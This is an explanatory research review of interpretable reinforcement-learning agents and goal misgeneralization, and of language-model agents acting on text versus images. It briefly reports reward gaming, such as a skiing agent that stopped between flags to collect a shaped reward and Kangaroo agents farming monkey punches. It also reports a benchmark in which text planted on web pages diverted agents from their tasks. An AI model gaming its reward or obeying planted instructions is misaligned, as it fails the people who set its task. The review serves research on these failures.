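The object-list agents in the Pong study are SCoBots ("successive concept bottleneck agents"), the same kind as the tree agent in the HackAtari comparison. A concept bottleneck is a stage at which all the information passing through a model takes the form of quantities that people understand. The agent works in stages:

1. An object extractor lists each object's type, current and previous position, size, orientation and main colour.
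2. A relation extractor applies fixed functions to this list, such as the distance between two objects along one axis, or an object's speed.
3. During training, a small neural network learns from reward to choose actions based on these relations.
4. An algorithm called VIPER then trains a decision tree to copy the network, and the tree replaces the network in the finished agent.

The relations matter because an ordinary decision tree compares one number at a time with a fixed threshold. Suppose the ball and the paddle can each be at any of 100 heights. If the tree receives the difference between the heights, it needs only two endpoints to tell whether the ball is above the paddle. If it receives the heights separately, it needs at least 199 to be right in every case. A neural network can calculate the difference itself. This fits the study's results, in which removing the relations hurt the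 tree agents in six of nine games but noticeably affected the network agents in only one.

The object extractor in these experiments read objects from the game's memory rather than from images, so the agent received nearly perfect privileged state. To simulate a worse extractor, the researchers hid objects 5% of the time and added position errors of about three pixels. Agents with a network policy still learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo.

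In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) replaced the memory reader with a detector that learned without labels to find objects in images. They also converted the policy network into a set of if-then rules that vote on the action. For each game, the table gives the average score of the best set-up that used both learned objects and rules.

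| Source of the objects | Policy | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game memory | Network | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Game memory | Rules | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Learned from images | Network | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Learned from images | Rules | 14.4 | 51.8 |

An ordinary pixel agent scored 16.4 in Pong and 90.3 in Boxing. An agent that starts from images can have a readable policy, but such an agent scored slightly lower in Pong and much lower in Boxing, where the detector caused most of the drop. Each score is an average of only five episodes, so small differences may be due to chance.

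A faulty detector can also make a readable policy misleading. In a skiing game, the detector labelled many trees as the player. A rule such as "if the player is left of the flag, turn right" would still look sensible, but the agent could be acting on the position of a tree.

### Kangaroo and a badly specified reward

The Pong study also examined Kangaroo, where punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points than climbing to the joey. The reward was at fault, so removing an object from the input would not fix the problem. The researchers added a reward for climbing and for moving along each platform toward the joey. Object-list agents trained with this added reward completed the level, whereas pixel agents and object-list agents trained without it scored fairly high but did not complete it.

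Named concepts make it easy to write a new reward, but the new reward can be wrong. In the skiing game, the researchers added a reward based on the player's distance from the next two flags, to encourage the agent to ski between them. The agent learned to stop between the flags. It kept going only after the researchers added a reward for speed.

### A tree that follows the wall

DistShift is a small grid world in which an agent has to reach a goal square without stepping into lava. During training, the goal is always in the same corner and the lava never moves. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) trained a decision tree on this task with a method called SYMPOL. Each node in the tree tests whether a particular kind of object is on a particular square of the agent's 3 by 3 view.

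The tree solved the training level almost as efficiently as a neural network, with an average reward of 0.939 compared with 0.951. But its rules showed that it had learned only to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall. It had no rule for getting around lava or looking for the goal, so it had in effect memorized a route through one level.

Marton and colleagues then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck. Policies that people could not read failed in the same way. Researchers could predict the tree's failure by reading its questions, but they would have needed a well-chosen test to discover a network's. A new tree, trained with the goal and lava in random places, included questions that identified the goal, and it solved the randomized levels.

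Marton and colleagues present this as goal misgeneralization, but it better fits the definition of a capability failure, because an agent that gets stuck isn't competently pursuing another goal. As in Pong, the tree shows the rule the agent follows, but people still have to decide whether that rule amounts to a goal.

SYMPOL trains a decision tree directly on reward instead of first training a network and then copying it into a tree, so the tree that people read is the same policy that was trained on reward. This is difficult because a tree's yes-or-no answers change in jumps, while gradient descent needs smooth changes. SYMPOL uses the yes-or-no answers when the agent acts but calculates the training updates as if the answers changed smoothly.

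A tree copied from a neural network can differ greatly from that network. On a task that requires swinging a pendulum upright, a neural network scored −191, a small tree copied from a network scored −1,251, and SYMPOL's tree scored −323. A copy that performs so much worse is a poor guide to what the network learned. In DistShift, however, copied trees scored at least as well as the network.

A tree trained directly on reward can still perform much worse than a network. On a task where the agent lands a spacecraft, a network scored 241 and SYMPOL's tree scored −57. Trees can also be too large to read. SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average, but Marton and colleagues note that VIPER produces trees with 1,000 nodes. Few people could work out a goal from a tree that large, even if every input had a name.

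A tree needs meaningful inputs as well. A tree trained on raw pixels might test whether the red value of one pixel was above 0.4, which would reveal little about the agent's goal. Marton (2026) notes in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that tree-based models struggle with images, so the tree would probably also perform badly.

### Looking for the coin inside a network

Researchers have to infer what a pixel-trained network represents. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* with a CoinRun agent that ran past misplaced coins. They wanted the agent to hand control to an expert in unfamiliar situations. When they used the agent's uncertainty about its next action as the signal, it mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin.

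To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. One received the screen image, and the other received only the activity of the agent's second-to-last layer.

| Controller's input | Asked for help with a coin present | Asked for help with no coin present |
|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 11.4% of the time | 0% of the time |
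| Agent's internal activity | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% of the time |

The first controller responded to the coin. The second asked for help near ledges, which often worked because many coins were on ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't seem to represent the coin at all.

The evidence is indirect, because the second controller learned from reward and may have found the ledge strategy before it learned to use a faint trace of the coin. The evidence also covers only one layer. A simple classifier trained to detect the coin from each layer's activity would test the claim more directly.

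An earlier study, *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), did find a coin detector in a CoinRun network. In the third of the network's five convolutional layers, the study found patterns of activity that corresponded to coins, enemies and buzzsaws. Coins raised the network's estimate of future reward, while hazards lowered it.

Researchers checked some of these patterns by editing the network. When they blinded it to the buzzsaw pattern, the share of levels it failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, with almost no effect on its other abilities. Making the buzzsaws completely invisible to the original network raised the figure to 32.20%, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

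The coin was always at the end of the level in this study, so the findings fit both "get the coin" and "go to the end". When Langosco and colleagues later ran the same network on levels with the coin elsewhere, it ignored the coin and went to the end. Those levels also didn't display the player's velocity, so the coin's position wasn't the only change. Still, the result shows that a network can have a coin detector, and even predict more reward when it detects a coin, without pursuing coins.

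The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A middle layer might detect coins and later layers might discard that information, although the researchers studied different networks.

Hilton and colleagues also found that networks trained on more varied levels were easier to interpret. Two researchers judged between 4% and 53% of the patterns interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels, and between 70% and 96% in networks trained on 100,000. These ratings were subjective. Hilton and colleagues suggest that interpretable features tend to appear for whatever varies in training, though they describe this explanation as highly unproven. If so, a network trained only on levels with the coin at the end would be unlikely to represent the coin separately from the end of the level.

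Researchers can sometimes redirect an agent by editing the features that track its goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identifies 11 channels that track the cheese in a maze network. The researchers edited these channels to make the agent head for a chosen square. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how readily the agent followed the path there, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network also tracked it in ways they hadn't found.

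### Reading plans in Sokoban

Studies of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, show that researchers need these methods even for a network trained on a symbolic grid. Symbolic input alone therefore doesn't make a network's goal readable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that received the exact contents of an 8 by 8 board as seven numbers per square. They first had to guess what a plan inside the network might consist of, and chose two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it.

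The researchers then trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict these facts from the network's activity. These probes did much better than similar probes trained on the board, which suggests that the network, rather than the probes, had computed the plan. The decoded plans usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets, and they improved when the agent had extra time to compute before moving.

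Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent used these plans by building levels with a short and a long route, then changing the network's activity to favour the long one. The change succeeded in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer, when the routes were for the agent itself, and in 56% to 81% when they were for a box. Random changes of a similar size succeeded in at most 34% of attempts.

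In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network of the same type that received one pixel for each square of the board, whose colour gave the square's contents. This encoding has three numbers per square instead of seven, but it leaves out no facts and has no changing artwork. They found a plan in the network that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead.

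Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then showed that they could read the plan without probes. Some channels were active on squares where the agent would later push a box in a particular direction, and others on squares where the agent itself would later move in a particular direction. They classed 59 of the network's 96 channels as carrying the plan. When they erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. They couldn't find a clear meaning for 21 channels.

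Researchers could therefore read plans from both encodings, and they read them more directly from the network trained on colours. That doesn't show that colours make plans easier to read, because the two groups used different methods and Taufeeque and colleagues could build on the earlier work. The network's design probably helped in both cases. Its internal activity is laid out like the board, with a location for each square, so the researchers knew where to look. A colour image with many pixels per square and changing artwork would be a harder test.

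Decoding an agent's plan also may not reveal its goal. Suppose researchers could decode the plan of the mouse that had learned to go to the corner of its maze. In a typical training level, the plan would fit both the intended goal and the learned one. They would still need a level where the two goals lead to different plans, although the plan could then reveal the wrong goal before the mouse moved.

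### Who chooses the concepts?

Agents like SCoBots are readable partly because people decided which facts and relations belong in the input. For each of the nine Atari games in the Pong study, the researchers chose which object properties, relations and actions to keep. This guidance helped in some games, but in Boxing the guided agent scored 69.0, while the agent with the full set of concepts scored 97.1. The researchers also note that a list of objects doesn't describe the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, so the agent would need another kind of concept for that game.

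*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) describes this manual selection as slow, dependent on expertise, and without any guarantee that the chosen concepts are good enough. The paper illustrates the difficulty with four numbered states in a loop, where an agent earns a reward in states 1 and 3. If its only concept is whether the state's number is even, the agent can stay put in the odd states and move in the even ones, for an average return of 9.5. If its only concept is whether the number is a multiple of 3, it can't distinguish state 1 from states 2 and 4, so it moves away from state 1 when it should stay, and its return falls to 9.1.

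Their algorithm automates the choice by looking for concepts that separate states with different consequences. For two states that the chosen concepts can't distinguish, it compares the expected return of each action in one state with that of the same action in the other. If the largest such difference is ε, the best policy using those concepts loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy overall, where γ is the discount factor. This guarantee can be weak. With γ at 0.99, the possible loss is 20,000ε. If each step earns between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100 in total, so the guarantee is informative only when ε is below 0.005. In experiments, the algorithm did better than the guarantee might suggest, recovering sets of concepts that people had chosen by hand and matching or exceeding their performance.

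The algorithm still needs a list of candidate concepts, which people or a language model must supply. It also might not remove a proxy. In ordinary Pong, "the opponent is above me" divides the states in almost the same way as "the ball is above me", so an algorithm that selects concepts only by their consequences in ordinary play could choose either. Raman and colleagues did not test this case. Adding games with a lazy opponent to the data would help, because the two concepts would then often call for different moves.

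## Do language-model agents act differently on text descriptions of a world than on images of it?

Language-model agents often act differently on a text description of a world than on an image of it, but neither input is better in every case. Until recently, most models did better with text. As of late 2026, the strongest models do as well or better with images in some games, though text still helps them in others. Most of the tests measure whether agents succeed, which is weak evidence about whether the input changes what they pursue.

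A pretrained language model has already learned from large amounts of text, and often from images, before it starts a task. Its goal tends to come from an instruction in the prompt as well as from a reward. A user can tell it what to fetch, which isn't possible with a maze-trained mouse. The model may still do something else, such as repeat what worked in its training.

Language-model agents receive the state as text, such as a description of a room, the output of a program that queries a game, or the element tree of a web page, which lists its buttons, links and text boxes.

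### One decision in a living room

In *ALFWorld* (2020), Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues built a set of household tasks that exist both as a text game and as simulated 3D rooms. A sample task in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) is to put a pillow in an armchair.

In the text game, the prompt contains this instruction, a list of ten skills such as "go to", "take" and "put", and a description of the room that names "armchair 1", "coffeetable 1" and other furniture. The model writes its next action one word or word fragment at a time. It might write "go to sofa 1", because pillows are often on sofas. The simulator carries out the action and returns a sentence about what is on the sofa, and the model then chooses another action.

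In the 3D room, the instruction and the skills can stay the same, but a picture from the agent's position replaces the description. An image encoder converts the picture into a series of vectors, which the language model processes along with the instruction. To write "go to sofa 1", the model now has to recognize the sofa and connect it with that name.

Text descriptions and images of the same world differ in information as well as encoding. ALFWorld's opening description lists every piece of furniture the agent can go to, including furniture behind it, while a single image shows only what is in view. The text leaves out colours, shapes and distances. It also removes variation in appearance, because an armchair is "armchair 1" whatever its fabric.

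### New rules and new pictures

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, ran text and image versions of two tasks. In a card game, the model writes an equation that combines the values of four cards to make 24. In a navigation task, it follows directions through city streets. The text versions describe the cards or landmarks, and the image versions show them.

The researchers gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that takes text and images, some initial training on example answers. They then continued training it in one of two ways, using the same amount of computation for each. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce more example answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) rewards the model's own answers when they are correct.

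Training used one rule, and the tests used a different one that was given in the prompt. In the card game, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In navigation, the model trained with compass directions but had to answer with "left" and "right" in the test. Separate tests kept the rules but changed the visuals, from black suits to red ones and from New York to other cities.

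| Test | Input | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New card values | Text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| New card values | Images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| New direction words | Text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| New direction words | Images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| New suit colours | Images | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| New cities | Images | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The figures for new direction words are the share of single steps the model got right. The figures for new cities are consistent with 3, 14 and 2 successes out of 18, so the test in new cities may have covered very few routes.

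RL helped and SFT hurt with both kinds of input. Poor vision can't explain the damage from SFT, because in the text version of the navigation task the model received a correct description and still fell from 80.8% to 1.3%. With images, the model also got worse at recognizing the cards as SFT continued on the card game, while RL made it better. Chu and colleagues suggest that SFT put too little weight on the few words that name the cards because the reasoning contains far more words.

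The card game can also distinguish three kinds of failure. Suppose the cards are a jack, an 8, a 4 and a 2, and the prompt gives the jack a value of 11. One correct answer is (11 − 8) × 4 × 2. A model that takes the 8 for a 6 has misread the scene. A model that reads the cards correctly but writes an expression that doesn't equal 24 has planned badly. A model that answers 10 + 8 + 4 + 2 has solved the puzzle correctly, but under the old rule that a jack counts as 10 instead of the rule in the prompt.

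This last failure resembles goal misgeneralization, because "count the jack as 10" and "follow the rule in the prompt" gave the same answers during training. Chu and colleagues show examples of a model reverting to the training rule in a run where RL began after too much SFT and couldn't undo its effects. But their main results are success rates, which count all three failures together. Failures on the navigation test also resemble goal misgeneralization less, since a model that answers "north" when it should answer "left" may still be heading for the right destination.

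### Does copying have to generalize badly?

Later studies suggest that SFT generalized poorly more because of the examples it was trained on than because it learns by copying. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) tested SFT on the same card game and on Sokoban. When the training prompts were varied and the example answers included written reasoning, SFT matched or beat RL, both under changed instructions and on harder puzzles. Varied prompts probably help for the same reason as levels that distinguish between possible goals.

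*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues' training examples contained no long written reasoning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for the cause of RL's advantage in the training data of models that take images, and narrows that advantage by filtering the data.

The amount of data matters too. In the usual comparison, RL draws eight attempts at each problem from the model, while SFT uses one correct answer. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. RL raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one answer per problem scored lower than RL. When they used as many attempts for SFT as for RL, about 138,000 including wrong ones, the difference disappeared. SFT scored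 higher than RL when a tenth of the attempts came from a larger model and the rest from the RL-trained one.

Hou and colleagues used only text, so their result doesn't show that more examples would also stop SFT from damaging a model's vision. The result does make it less likely that copying always transfers worse than learning from reward, even though the DRIFT robot policies also transferred better when they learned from reward.

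### Games as text and as images

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on six games, ranging from simple grid worlds to NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master. In the text version, the model reads a description of its surroundings, such as a key being one step to the right and two steps forward (an example from Epoch AI's *BALROG* page). The other version adds a picture of the current moment to the same text, so *BALROG* never tests images alone.

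Some models scored lower when a picture was added to the text description, even though the addition removed no information. GPT-4o's average score fell from 32.3% to 22.6%, and Llama 3.2 90B's fell from 27.3% to 21.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 32.6% to 35.5%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 21.0% to 25.8%.

These averages are hard to compare because one of the six games, TextWorld, has no pictures. Gemini scored zero on TextWorld after Google's own safety filter blocked it. If the second average covers only the other five games, dropping that zero would by itself raise Gemini's average from 21.0% to 25.2%, nearly the whole improvement. GPT-4o was one of the two best models at TextWorld, so leaving out that game would explain part of its fall. The result is also dated, since all these models are from 2024.

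*VisGym* (January 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by presenting four puzzles either as images or as drawings made of keyboard characters. GPT-5 still did better with the characters, often succeeding three to four times as frequently as with images. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with characters on one puzzle, worse on another and about the same on two. Open-weight models struggled with both formats.

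By October 2026, images had the advantage in at least one setting. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied ARC-AGI-3, a set of small visual games in which players must work out both the rules and the objective. Each frame is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, which a model can receive as rows of numbers or as a picture. Both formats contain the same information, so comparing them is close to a pure test of encoding. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with first-time human players, and unfinished levels count as zero.

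GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly scored 13.33 with the organizers' standard set-up and number grids. When Han and colleagues replaced the grids with pictures, it scored 47.32. They then gave the model notes, more time, a store of every past frame and tools for inspecting those frames. With these additions, it scored 99.00 from pictures and did about as well from number grids, though with slightly more actions. Claude Opus 5.0 scored a perfect 100 from pictures.

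So the advantage of pictures nearly vanished once the model had better tools. Memory is a likely reason. A number grid takes about 4,000 tokens (the small units in which language models process input), while a picture takes about 308. A model with a limit of 200,000 tokens can therefore hold about 50 number grids or 650 pictures at once. A store of past frames makes that limit less important. The image agent's tools also included one that returns exact colour values for chosen pixels, so the agent could read part of the state as numbers.

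Appearance still affected performance. When Han and colleagues drew the same games in 3D, the score fell to 84.12 and the model took far more actions. They caution that both models came out after the games were public, so the games may have been in the training data.

### A text-world teacher for a visual agent

ALFWorld pairs a text game with 3D rooms, so an agent can be trained on text and then moved to images. Shridhar and colleagues trained an agent called BUTLER in the text game. For the 3D rooms, they added an object detector that converts each picture into a sentence like those in the game, and a controller that turns an action such as "go to" into movements.

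In unfamiliar rooms, BUTLER completed 35% of tasks in the text game. In the 3D version, it completed 26% with perfect object detection and navigation, and 10% with the real detector and controller. About 9 points of the drop came mainly from physical limits that the text game ignores, such as a pot that is too big for the microwave. The other 16 points came from errors by the detector and controller. Agents that received image features instead of sentences did worse, completing 4.5% to 6.0% of tasks.

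Shridhar and colleagues also compared training in the text game with training in the 3D rooms. The text-trained agent completed more tasks in unfamiliar rooms (34.3% against 23.1%) but fewer in familiar ones (27.1% against 33.6%). Both agents had perfect object detection in that test, so neither had to interpret an image. The test therefore compares practice in a simple world with practice in one with physics, although the result is often taken as favouring text over pixels.

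*Embodied Multi-Modal Agent trained by an LLM from a Parallel TextWorld* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses the pairing differently. The finished agent, EMMA, acts directly on images, but a language model that reads text teaches it through a version of DAgger. Software turns the simulator's records for each image into a matching text description. The teacher uses these descriptions to review EMMA's attempt and writes feedback, which it keeps for later attempts. It then gives the action it would have taken at each step, and EMMA is trained to prefer those actions to its own.

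If *a** is the teacher's action, *a* is EMMA's and *o* is the image, this training minimizes

−log σ( β log[π(*a**|*o*) / π₀(*a**|*o*)] − β log[π(*a*|*o*) / π₀(*a*|*o*)] )

where π is EMMA's policy, π₀ is the policy it started from, β is a setting and σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as EMMA makes the teacher's action more likely and its own less likely, relative to where it began.

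EMMA, an image agent trained with a text-reading teacher, completed 82% of 134 unfamiliar tasks. The same kind of image model completed 22% after training on fixed recordings. The best text agent, Reflexion, which improves over repeated attempts, completed 91%. A text-reading teacher can thus bring an image agent close to the level of text agents. The text covers only what the agent has observed, which should keep the imitation gap small, but the teacher also remembers earlier attempts, while EMMA acts on the current image alone.

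EMMA also completed most tasks when people wrote the instructions in their own words, with unfamiliar verbs and objects. Its success rate fell from 82% to 68%, and Reflexion's fell from 91% to 78%. The success rate of the image model trained on recordings fell from 22% to 1%. Yang and colleagues conclude that EMMA learned some of its teacher's flexibility with language. They didn't test whether it would also learn a wrong goal from its teacher.

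The EMMA paper also reports that EMMA was more robust to noise than Reflexion, but that comparison is weaker because the same noise rate doesn't necessarily damage images and text equally. The researchers cropped and enlarged random parts of the images, and replaced random words in the text with arbitrary ones. A slightly cropped image of a kitchen still shows a kitchen, whereas a wrong word can make the text describe a lamp instead of an apple.

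Stronger models haven't removed the difference between the text and image versions of ALFWorld. *RoboAgent* (2026) reports that planning is easier in the text version and attributes this to the difficulty of recognizing objects and their properties in images.

### Element trees and screenshots

An agent that operates a computer can receive a screenshot or an accessibility tree. *OS-Omni* (2026) describes the tree as a structured model of the screen's contents that operating systems and browsers produce for assistive software such as screen readers. Each entry describes one element, such as a button, so the agent can refer to the button by name instead of working out where to click.

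The tree contains only what the software's developers put into it, so it can leave out part of the software's state. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examined collections of app screens and found that about 43% of the elements that need a description have none. For controls where users enter something, the figure is 73%. Both percentages are probably a little high, because the method doesn't separate decorative images from meaningful ones. If a delete button has no description, an agent with only the tree gets an unnamed button, though a screenshot would show it a picture of a bin.

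*Tactile* (2026) adds that trees can be out of date or misleading, and recommends using the tree first and falling back on vision. But it describes screenshot-based control as the dominant approach, and OS-Omni's main test gives agents only screenshots.

Test results from trees may also be too optimistic. *HealthAdminBench* (2026) tests agents on hospital paperwork, giving them either screenshots or a tree in which every interactive element has a stable identifier. Its designers acknowledge that real hospital and insurance systems typically don't expose such identifiers, so the identifiers are privileged state for an agent that will work on those systems.

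Accessibility trees can also slow agents down. In *OSWorld-Human* (2025), adding the tree to the screenshot caused long delays in office programs with many elements and added up to thousands of tokens to each prompt. With the tree, agents took fewer steps in some programs but more in Chrome and Visual Studio Code.

### What game agents receive

Language-model agents that play video games don't all receive the same kind of input. According to Han and colleagues, Voyager, an early Minecraft agent, combined structured observations from the game with a library of skills written as programs. It never had to interpret the screen. SIMA 2, a later agent from Google DeepMind, works directly from visual observations in many games.

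Earlier Pokémon runs by frontier models supplemented the screen with facts from the game's memory, such as the player's position. Completing a game is evidence about a model's vision only if the run did not use these aids. More recent runs have moved towards using images alone. In a June 2026 post, Karten treats Claude Fable 5's completion of Pokémon FireRed as an example of image-only play, and mentions an earlier demonstration with a much smaller model.

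*LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these inputs within Minecraft. Its agents play eight survival stages, from gathering wood to fighting a dragon, and are scored on the percentage of checkpoints they pass. Claude Opus 5.5 averages 30.3% with screenshots, a keyboard and a mouse, in a world that keeps running while the model thinks. It gets 51.2% with text queries and simple commands such as "mine this block", and 98.9% with tools that reveal hidden objects and automate whole routines.

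Most of that last improvement comes from automation written for Minecraft survival. On 20 player-made maps with mazes, puzzles and jumping courses, Opus 5.5 scores 10.8, 28.4 and 39.6 with the same three set-ups.

The text queries and simple commands change both the input and the actions, so Xie and colleagues also varied the input and the actions separately, pausing the game while the model generated its response. The table gives average stage scores. A few scores for text with keyboard and mouse come from subtracting the gains Xie and colleagues report.

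| Agent | Screenshots, keyboard and mouse | Text, keyboard and mouse | Text, simple commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.4 | 38.6 | 81.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15.8 | 27.7 | 75.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21.0 | 42.2 | 70.5 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 21.4 | 45.1 | 45.2 |

Three of the four agents did better when text replaced the screenshots. The fourth, Opus 5.5, did equally well with either, and scored highest (55.8) when it got screenshots with a short text readout. It apparently gets useful information from the screenshots that the text leaves out.

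The simple commands helped greatly when the input was text, except for GLM-5.3-flash. With screenshots they made little difference, because the agent still had to find its target in the picture and give the pixel coordinates. When a study switches from screenshots and mouse clicks to text and named commands, an improvement attributed to the text may therefore also depend on the commands. Each score comes from a single run per stage, so differences of a few points mean little.

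### Misreading, bad planning and ignoring the instruction

Misreading the scene is the easiest failure to demonstrate, since adding a correct description should fix it. In LiveCraft, the text readout raised all four agents' scores by 2.3 to 17.4 points. *Gym-V* (2026) also tested the effect of adding text, but during reinforcement learning. On a longest-path puzzle, a model trained on images alone made little progress, while one that also got captions soon came close to the best possible score.

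When an agent fails despite having a correct description of the world, the problem is probably in its planning. In *BALROG*, GPT-4o often died in NetHack from eating rotten food, even though it correctly identified rotten food as dangerous when the researchers asked. Paglieri and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap". *Where It Breaks* (2026) diagnoses a Pac-Man agent, an early version of which was given mazes as text. Before training, that version never cleared the hardest mazes, so the task was still hard without images.

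The form of the input can also change how a model uses facts that it has read correctly. *Reading is not Reasoning* (2026) studies agents that search for answers to questions and receive the record of their earlier steps either as text or as a picture of that text. The picture changed whether an agent kept searching, what it searched for and when it stopped. Reinforcement learning then improved the picture-based agent's decisions without improving its reading. Its accuracy rose from 14.0% to 40.1%, while its ability to answer questions about the record fell slightly, from 82.8% to 78.2%.

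None of these paired comparisons measures how often an agent competently pursues something other than its instruction. The card game of Chu and colleagues comes closest, since it tests a new instruction with both text and images. Success rates fell after SFT in both versions, but they don't measure how many wrong answers were correct under the old rule. Those answers would be easy to count by recalculating each equation with the jack worth 10.

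*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested whether text planted on web pages could divert an agent from its task. It did so 8.7% of the time when the agent had only the element tree and 10.5% when it also had screenshots, a difference that could easily be chance.

GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in LiveCraft fits none of the three failures well. In all 16 of its screenshot runs on the survival stages, it stopped with most of its time left and stated that the objective was incomplete. It had not lost track of the instruction, and it was not pursuing another goal. On a longer task with text and simple commands, it stopped after half an hour when the game ran in real time, but used the full ten hours when the game paused for it to think. Its score rose from 7.9 in real time to 43.4 with pauses, and the higher score was similar to the other agents' scores.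 A low score from screenshots can therefore mean that an agent gave up early, not only that it saw poorly.
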